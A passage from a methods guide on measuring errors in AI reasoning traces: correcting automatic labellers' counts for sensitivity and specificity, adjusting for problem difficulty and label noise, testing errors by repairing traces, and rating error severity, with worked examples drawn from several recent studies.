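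The team should then calculate the model's sensitivity and specificity for each category. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of traces with the error that the model flags, and specificity is the share of traces without the error that it does not flag. The team should also report how many traces each figure is based on. If the sample contains five cases of a category and the model flags four, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%.

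The team can use the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, to decide whether the model could replace a human annotator. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining annotators.

Suppose annotators A, B and C label 200 errors, and the test leaves out A. The model and A match B and C equally well on 150 errors, the model matches them better on 30, and A matches them better on 20. The model is therefore at least as good as A on 180 errors (90%), and A is at least as good as the model on 170 (85%). Because the model is cheaper than a person, the test allows it to be somewhat worse, and then checks that the result is statistically significant. The test repeats this comparison for B and C, and the model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.

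The study of agents solving puzzles together lacked this fairer comparison. But the model can pass easily if the annotators are inconsistent. It can also pass overall while failing on a rare category, so the team needs the scores for each category.

### Correcting the count of a rare category

A labeller with good overall scores can still report rare errors far too often. MAST's labeller has a sensitivity of 0.77, and its published scores imply a specificity of about 0.97. If an error occurs in 20 of 1,000 traces (2%), the labeller would find about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 29 (3%) of the other 980. It would therefore report the error in about 4.5% of traces, more than twice the true rate, and about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

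The same labeller underreports common errors. If an error is present in 40% of traces, the labeller reports it in about 33%. Changes also look smaller than they are. If the rare error doubled from 2% to 4%, the reported rate would rise by only a third, from 4.5% to 6.0%.

A standard formula from epidemiology corrects for this:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

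Here, that is (0.0448 + 0.97 - 1) / (0.77 + 0.97 - 1), or 0.0148 / 0.74, which gives back the 2%.

For rare errors, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. It would be 0.7% if the true specificity were 0.96 and 3.3% if it were 0.98. To measure specificity to within one percentage point, people would have to check about 1,100 traces that don't contain the error. The formula can give a negative rate, which means that false alarms alone could explain all the flags.

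Having people read every trace that the model flags often takes less work. In this example, they would read 45 traces and confirm about 15. Dividing 15 by the sensitivity of 0.77 gives about 20 again, and the team does not need to know the specificity. The team still needs enough real examples to measure sensitivity, which it may have to collect from user complaints or earlier annotation. With only 15 confirmed cases, the estimate of 20 is uncertain by about 10 in either direction, even if the sensitivity is exactly right.

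### Repeating the check

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the traces. A new model may make subtler mistakes or write down less of its reasoning, so the labeller finds a smaller share of its errors. Suppose two models both make an error in 20% of traces, but the labeller's sensitivity is 0.77 for the old model and 0.50 for the new one. With a specificity of 0.97 for both, the reported rate falls from 17.8% to 12.4%, and the new model appears to have improved by almost a third. Correcting the new figure with the old sensitivity gives 12.7%, still far below the true 20%.

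The team therefore needs a new human-labelled sample whenever the model producing the traces changes substantially. If the labeller changes, for example because a provider updates its underlying model, the team can rerun it on the old sample to see whether its labels have shifted.

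## Testing whether error categories predict harm

A corrected count shows how often an error occurs but not how much damage it does. To measure the damage, a team chooses an outcome outside the trace, labels the traces without knowing their outcomes, and compares outcomes for traces with and without each error. Then it repairs the error and checks whether the outcome changes. Without the repair, a category may seem harmful only because it is common on hard problems.

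### Choosing the outcome

Possible outcomes include a wrong answer, a failed task, a biased output and an injury. Wrong answers are the easiest to count, but a change that reduces one bad outcome can increase another.

*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied which kinds of reasoning lead to biased answers. The team used BBQ, a test with questions about people from two social groups. Some questions contain enough information to answer, and for the rest the right answer is "unknown". They counted an answer as biased only if it was wrong and matched the stereotype behind the question.

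One prompt told the models to use only the given text and to watch for bias. It lowered Qwen3-14B's error rate on the unanswerable questions from 1.30% to 0.16%, but raised it from 11.06% to 29.15% on the answerable ones, where most errors were needless answers of "unknown". A team that counted wrong answers would reject this prompt, while one that counted biased answers would keep it, because biased answers occur mostly on the unanswerable questions.

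The outcome also has to be defined separately from the error category. A label such as "stopped before the task was finished" will predict failed tasks almost perfectly, because failure is part of its definition.

### Labelling without knowing the outcome

Annotators who know that an answer is wrong tend to look harder for an error and to blame the wrong answer on whatever they find. Smink (2026) shows how much this can matter in *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. A scoping error attaches a number to the wrong thing, such as the wrong year, unit or population. A small reasoning model checked numerical claims and answered questions about financial reports, and a person labelled 79 of its traces.

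| | Fact-checking | Financial questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traces with a scoping error | 17 of 38 | 11 of 41 |
| Scoping errors judged to have contributed to a wrong answer | 6 of 17 (35.3%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
| Wrong answers with a contributing scoping error | 6 of 19 (32%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Wrong answers among traces with a scoping error | 9 of 17 (53%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Wrong answers among traces without one | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |

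The thesis highlights the figures in the second row, 35.3% and 81.8%. These are shares of scoping errors and are easy to misread as shares of wrong answers, which are in the third row. The last two rows are the most useful for predicting outcomes. Scoping errors made a large difference on financial questions and almost none in fact-checking. But the samples are tiny, and one person did most of the labelling.

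Smink also gave a language model the correct answers and had it label the full test sets. In fact-checking, the human annotator found scoping errors in 42.1% of traces with right answers and 47.4% of traces with wrong ones. The model found them in 4.8% of traces with right answers and 42.0% of traces with wrong ones. The model also judged that 93.2% of the errors it found had contributed to a wrong answer, while the annotator judged that 35.3% of theirs had.

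With the model's labels, 94% of fact-checking traces with a scoping error were wrong, against 51% of the rest. That is a gap of 43 percentage points, where the person's labels gave a gap of 5. A team that relied on the model would conclude that scoping errors are an excellent predictor of wrong verdicts, when much of the link probably came from showing it the answers. (The model was small and missed most of the errors the person had found, so a better one might do less damage.)

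It is safest to have one group judge the outcomes and another label the traces. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* separates the two tasks only partly, because the same bilingual annotators did both. They first saw only the English sentence and its translation and decided whether the translation preserved the meaning. They then saw the trace, with a suspected error highlighted. The trace therefore couldn't influence their verdict on the translation, but having just judged the translation could still influence their verdict on the reasoning.

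### Why the most common error may be the wrong priority

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled traces, 338 of them with wrong answers, and two categories to compare.

| | Category A | Category B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traces with the error | 400 | 50 |
| Wrong answers among them | 140 (35%) | 40 (80%) |
| Traces without the error | 600 | 950 |
| Wrong answers among them | 198 (33%) | 298 (31%) |
| Extra wrong answers | 8 | 24 |

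A is eight times as common as B (400 traces against 50) and appears in more of the wrong answers (140 against 40). But traces with A are wrong only two percentage points more often than traces without it, so eliminating A might prevent 8 wrong answers (2% of 400), if A causes them. For B the gap is about 49 points, so eliminating it might prevent roughly 24 (49% of 50), about three times as many, under the same assumption.

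The team should calculate the uncertainty before dropping A. The 95% interval for A's gap is about -4 to +8 points, or from 16 fewer wrong answers to 32 more. For B it is 37 to 60 points, or 19 to 30 more wrong answers. B is clearly linked to wrong answers and A may not be, but A is so common that even a small effect could add up to more wrong answers than B's.

Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, found a similar pattern when they used MAST's failure modes to label runs by agents that investigate computer outages. The most common mode was repeating a step, which made up 15.7% of the failures they recorded. But with Gemini 3 Flash, repetition appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Some repetition is probably a normal part of searching for a cause.

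Incorrect verification, where an agent approves a faulty result, made up only 9.1% of the failures but separated failed runs from successful ones much better. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap comes from the definition, since a failed run is more likely to contain a faulty result for the agent to approve.

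These percentages also differ from those in the example because they show how many failed runs contain the error. A developer usually wants to know how many runs with the error fail, which depends on the overall failure rate. If half of all runs failed, 83% of Gemini's runs with incorrect verification would be failures, compared with 54% if one run in five failed.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Category B might be common on hard problems without making a wrong answer more likely. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 traces are attempts at hard problems, with 240 wrong answers, and the other 700 are attempts at easy ones, with 98 wrong answers. Suppose also that all 50 cases of B are on hard problems.

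| | With B | Without B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard problems | 40 of 50 wrong (80%) | 200 of 250 wrong (80%) |
| Easy problems | none | 98 of 700 wrong (14%) |
| All problems | 40 of 50 wrong (80%) | 298 of 950 wrong (31%) |

The totals match those in the first example, but B now makes no difference among hard problems. The whole 49-point gap comes from which problems B occurs in, so a team would gain nothing by fixing B.

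The most direct way to adjust for this is to have the model attempt each problem many times and compare attempts at the same problem, so that difficulty is constant. If 20 attempts at a problem include 6 with B, the team compares those 6 with the other 14. It then averages the differences over all the problems.

If there are too few attempts per question, a regression can control for several measured factors, but it shouldn't control for anything the error causes. For instance, if B leads the model into a long stretch of wrong reasoning, controlling for trace length would remove part of B's real effect.

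Ramineni and colleagues tested whether behaviours in 125,487 traces from two Qwen3 models predicted biased answers. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a biased answer change when a behaviour is present, and adjusted for the prompt, question type, social category and model. The best predictor was "overthinking", which the codebook defines as excessive doubt, including returning to the same answer options more than three times. Bringing in outside knowledge about a social group also raised the odds.

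Unsupported assumptions about a group, the codebook's closest category to openly stereotyped reasoning, had no significant effect of their own. The team concludes that bias often comes from less obvious reasoning patterns. That may be too strong, because the same analysis found that these assumptions mattered much more on unanswerable questions, with an odds ratio of 4.88 for the combination. Since the regression includes this combination, the separate coefficient for group assumptions probably describes only answerable questions, where biased answers hardly ever occur. Group assumptions may still be harmful on unanswerable questions.

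Overthinking could also be partly a sign of difficulty. A model is more likely to go back and forth on a question it finds confusing, and the regression adjusted for broad question types but not for individual questions. The researchers did check that trace length doesn't explain the effect.

### How unreliable labels hide a link

Random mistakes in labelling make a category look less predictive than it is. The classical formula is:

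observed correlation = true correlation x square root of (reliability of labels x reliability of outcome)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in the labels that reflects real differences rather than noise. Suppose the true correlation between an error and wrong answers is 0.5, the labels have a reliability of 0.58, and the answer key is perfect. The square root of 0.58 is about 0.76, so the team will observe a correlation of about 0.38. If the outcome is also a judgement, with a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation falls to 0.34. (Kappa is only a rough substitute for reliability in this formula.)

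This affects how categories rank as well as the size of their correlations. A category with a true correlation of 0.4 and a label reliability of 0.9 would also show a correlation of 0.38. The two categories would look equally important, although the one that is harder to label is the better predictor. Comparing raw correlations therefore favours errors that are easy to spot, such as arithmetic slips.

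Suppose an automatic labeller finds 77% of the traces that contain category B and wrongly flags 3% of the others, which are about the rates worked out earlier for MAST's labeller. It would flag about 67 traces, of which 38 or 39 really contain B. About 59% of the flagged traces would have wrong answers, compared with 32% of the rest. Labelling mistakes alone would shrink the gap from 49 percentage points to 27.

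The labels in the bias study varied a lot in quality. The labelling model agreed with people at a kappa of 0.64 to 0.84 on four of the behaviours, including overthinking and group assumptions, but at only 0.30 to 0.46 on acknowledging bias and using outside knowledge about the topic. The team dropped two further labels that scored below 0.3. Using outside knowledge had no significant independent effect in the regression, but there may be an effect that the label was too noisy to show.

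Smink's larger analysis has a similar weakness. Its automatic labeller was more careful and checked each number separately, but its labels for whole traces matched a person's only moderately (F1 scores of 57.9 and 64.7 out of 100). In two of three settings, traces with a scoping error had between 0.58 and 0.89 times the odds of being right as traces without one. The third setting, where the evidence came from noisy search results, showed no clear link. A weak association is hard to interpret when the labels match a person's only moderately.

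Dividing the observed correlation between an error category and harm by the square root of the labels' reliability roughly corrects for annotators' mistakes, but only if those mistakes are random. When annotators know the outcome, their mistakes are biased toward it, and the observed correlation can be too strong instead of too weak.

### Errors that never reach the answer

An error can make the answer wrong through the written reasoning only if a later step uses it. In *ReasoningFlow* (June 2026), Lee, Agarwal and colleagues identified which errors later steps use by turning each trace into a network of steps. Each step gets one of eight labels for what it does, and each link between steps gets one of 14 labels.

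The step labels are planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection and conclusion. A step is usually a sentence, but the annotators split sentences with two functions, such as "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." Links always run from an earlier step to a later one. A link can mean, for instance, that the later step follows from the earlier one, carries out a plan, starts a check, or contradicts something the model wrote before.

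Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces on mathematics, physics and chemistry, with two people working independently on each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.885 for the step labels and 0.919 for the links, which is very high for such a detailed scheme. All the annotators received the same division into steps, and they had designed the scheme themselves, so newcomers would probably agree less. The scores also measure agreement only on what each step does, not on which steps are wrong.

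Language models then labelled 1,260 traces from five models, with about 248,000 steps. On the mathematics and science questions, another language model judged whether each reasoning step was correct. By following the links, the team could sort errors by what became of them. For the reasoning models, the results were:

| What happened to the error | Share of erroneous steps |
| --- | --- |
| No link to a final answer ("unused") | 79.6% |
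| Linked to a correct answer ("neglected") | 6.0% |
| Linked to a wrong answer ("faithful") | 14.4% |

In the clinic trace, step 2 would be classed as "faithful" because the 105 leads to the wrong number of weeks. The claim about shelf life would be "unused". If there were 6 boxes instead of 12, the seven-day week would be "neglected" because the answer would still be right.

Most unused errors occurred in approaches that the model abandoned. Models also caught many mistakes soon after making them. They checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and a finished answer about six times. When a model explicitly corrected a step, 84% of the new versions were right, compared with 64% of the originals. One model added 16 and 13 to get 31 while working out a molecular weight, then noticed the mistake and wrote 16 + 29 = 45, using the correct sum of 29.

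These figures suggest that a raw count of errors mostly measures how much a model explores, and they fit Pitre and colleagues' finding that reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates. But the exact split depends on the automatic links, which matched the human ones with an F1 score of only 0.646. The score was 0.869 on traces where the researchers had edited the model's links instead of starting afresh, but editors tend to leave plausible links alone, which may have raised the score. Missing links matter because an error often reaches the answer through several steps. If a labeller finds each link 90% of the time, it will find all five links in a chain only 59% of the time. Some of the errors in the 79.6% may therefore have reached an answer.

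The links also describe the text rather than the computation behind it. Lee and colleagues compared them with a measure of how much hiding one step changes the model's predictions for a later one. That measure predicted the links no better than assuming that each step depends on the ones just before it. An error could have influenced the model even if no later sentence mentions it, and a sentence that seems to support the answer may not have affected it.

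### Repairing the error

A team can test whether an error matters by correcting it and letting the model continue. For the clinic trace, the team would replace "105 a week" with "90 a week", delete everything after step 2, and have the model finish the solution perhaps 20 times. If most of the new answers are 5, the error in step 2 caused the wrong answer. Correcting the quotient in step 3 should leave the answer at 4.

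Two comparisons are necessary. One deletes the same steps and lets the model continue without a correction, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. The other rewords a correct step of similar length, because any change to the text might affect the answer.

The April 2026 translation study repaired traces in this way. Two small models wrote out their reasoning as they translated English sentences, and a language model looked for errors in the traces. In one trace, Qwen3-8B translated a chick's "down" into Spanish as "plumilla", a pen nib, and the mistake reached the final translation. The researchers then edited the trace and had the same model translate again with the new version as a guide.

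With Qwen3-8B, adding a phrase of doubt before the faulty step, or deleting the step, removed fewer than 7% of the detected errors from the translation. The same small edits removed between 41% and 60% with Ministral-3-8B. Deleting the error and regenerating the rest of the trace removed 50% to 63% of Qwen's errors, but translation quality usually fell, so the new reasoning seems to have introduced new problems. Replacing the trace with one written from a reference translation removed the most errors, 72% to 84%, but this is a weak test of the reasoning because such a trace practically contains the answer.

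The human checks partly explain the poor results. In Spanish, where most of the translations were fine, the annotators confirmed only 50% of the suspected errors, and correcting a step that wasn't wrong can't improve the translation. But small edits also failed in Urdu, where the annotators confirmed 93% of the suspected errors and none of the 30 translations got a majority verdict of acceptable. Qwen3-8B apparently produced many of its words without relying on individual steps of the trace. An error in the trace can therefore match an error in the output without having caused it, perhaps because both come from the same gap in the model's knowledge.

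Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, used a different intervention. They cut traces off after every line and forced the model to answer immediately, which shows when it could first answer correctly. Reasoning after that point was merely verbose if the model kept the correct answer, and harmful if it ended with a wrong one.

On a set of questions about diagrams, for example, the model VL-Rethinker answered 83.6% correctly when it finished its traces. Stopping each trace at the first correct answer would have raised this to 90.7%, but that is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the answer. The higher figure also slightly overstates how good the early answers were, because a model that keeps changing its answer has many chances to be right by luck. The researchers point out, however, that harmful cases were more common on open questions (24%)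 than on multiple-choice ones (11%), whereas lucky guesses should produce the opposite pattern.

Among 4,842 harmful traces, logical errors and misreading the image again caused most of the damage, while calculation errors caused only a small share. These results are useful for setting priorities because they count only errors in traces that had already reached the right answer. "Overthinking" also needs a careful definition, because a category that included all unnecessary reasoning would mix harmless repetition with the steps that overturned correct answers.

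An easier intervention is to discard flagged traces and see whether the remaining answers are better. Ramineni and colleagues had four other models answer each question eight times and took a majority vote. Leaving out traces with signs of biased reasoning lowered the rate of biased answers for all four, for example from 12.36% to 7.36% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Smink's similar filter for scoping errors gave small gains with one model (1.4 points in the harder fact-checking setting, 0.5 on financial questions) and small losses with another. Filtering can show that a label is useful for choosing between answers, but not that the error caused the bad ones, because the flagged traces may differ in other ways.

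### Rating how bad an error is

Some outcomes happen too rarely or too slowly for researchers to count them. A clinic can't wait for patients to be injured before deciding which errors to fix, so annotators rate how serious each error is or could be. These ratings need the same checks as any other label.

*Reasoning Jury* has a panel of language models look for flawed steps and rate their severity as neutral, minor, major or fatal. The researchers tested whether the panel finds the right steps but not whether its severity ratings are accurate. However, they compared the ratings with final answers in 1,920 attempts at competition problems by one model. The panel found an average of 0.99 flaws in traces with right answers, 0.17 of them fatal, and 4.86 in traces with wrong answers, 2.31 of them fatal. Flaws overall were about five times as common in traces with wrong answers, but fatal flaws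 were about 14 times as common, so the severity level adds information beyond the number of flaws.

Even so, a flaw labelled "fatal" doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Four-fifths of the attempts were right, so by these averages about 23% of the fatal flaws were in traces that ended correctly. The test may also overstate how well fatal flaws predict wrong answers, because a model that can solve the problem will often detect a wrong answer even though the panel wasn't given the correct ones.

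When the original model retried the flagged problems, it got 76.2% right if it was given the panel's description and severity rating for each flaw, compared with 71.2% if it was told only where the flaws were. The model received the descriptions and ratings together, so the ratings may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

Translation researchers often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that gives each error a type and a severity and adds up penalty points. In a widely used version from Freitag and colleagues' *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a minor error adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it is a punctuation error. A major error adds 5, and a passage that isn't a translation at all adds 25. These weights are conventions, not measurements of harm. Five awkward phrases marked minor get the same penalty as one wrong dosage marked major, but they may not do as much damage.

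MQM has no single reliability score, because agreement depends on the languages and the annotators. Freitag and colleagues found that error analysis by professional translators was more dependable than ratings by non-specialists. The weights can turn a small disagreement into a large difference in score. A translation with one major and two minor errors loses 7 points, but it loses only 3 if another annotator considers the major error minor.

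Hospitals use an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a US body. It has nine categories based on what happened to the patient:

- A: circumstances that could lead to an error.
- B: an error that didn't reach the patient.
- C and D: an error that reached the patient without causing harm, although D required monitoring or action to make sure.
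- E to H: harm, from temporary harm that needed treatment to a need for life-saving intervention.
- I: an error that may have contributed to a death.

Forrey, Pedersen and Schneider tested its reliability in 2007 by asking 101 hospital staff to classify 27 invented cases. Kappa was 0.61 and rose to 0.74 when the researchers merged the nine categories into six.

The index measures consequences, so the same mistake can get different ratings. A tenfold overdose is rated B if a pharmacist catches it and I if it kills someone. The index is therefore a good outcome to predict but a poor label for the error itself. In MQM and *Reasoning Jury*, annotators rate the error, which they can do before anyone knows the consequences.

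Clinical studies of language models also tend to rate potential harm. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians compared model-written notes with consultation transcripts. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Invented statements | Omissions |
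| --- | --- | --- |
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rated major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

An invented statement was more than twice as likely as an omission to be a major error, but omissions were so much more common that they produced over three times as many major errors. A doctor checking a single note should therefore be most suspicious of invented statements, while a developer who wants fewer dangerous notes might start with omissions. The ratings are clinicians' predictions and were not checked against patient outcomes.

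### Whether harmless errors matter

One could argue that a team should ignore errors that don't change any outcome. Most of the errors that Lee and colleagues found were in abandoned attempts, and a model penalised for mistakes while exploring may explore less. The traces they studied also contain 161 apparent proofs by contradiction, in which the model deliberately assumes something false to refute it. Penalising every false statement would discourage sound methods like this as well as careless reasoning.

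The opposing argument is that a correct answer from an unsound process is partly luck, which doesn't carry over to the next problem. The seven-day-week mistake is harmless with 6 boxes of vials, but it changes the answer for 13 of the 20 stock sizes from 1 to 20 boxes. The division slip is different, because the model detected it and would probably detect it with other numbers too.

The argument is strongest when someone uses the trace itself. The translation study points out that an error in the reasoning can make users distrust a good translation. A developer who trains a new model on every trace with a correct answer would include unsound traces. On the competition problems, the *Reasoning Jury* panel found at least one flaw it rated minor or worse in 505 of the 1,536 traces with correct answers, although some of the 505 may be false alarms.

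Both arguments are partly right, and a team can test where they differ by taking errors that seemed harmless and rerunning the same reasoning on variations of the problem, with different quantities, dates or patients. An error that changes the answer in many variations deserves a fix even if it did no damage the first time. The team can give low priority to an error that never changes the answer, unless people read and act on the trace. For example, changing the number of boxes would not reveal the danger in "Such vials keep for a year", because the harm comes from a manager believing that claim.
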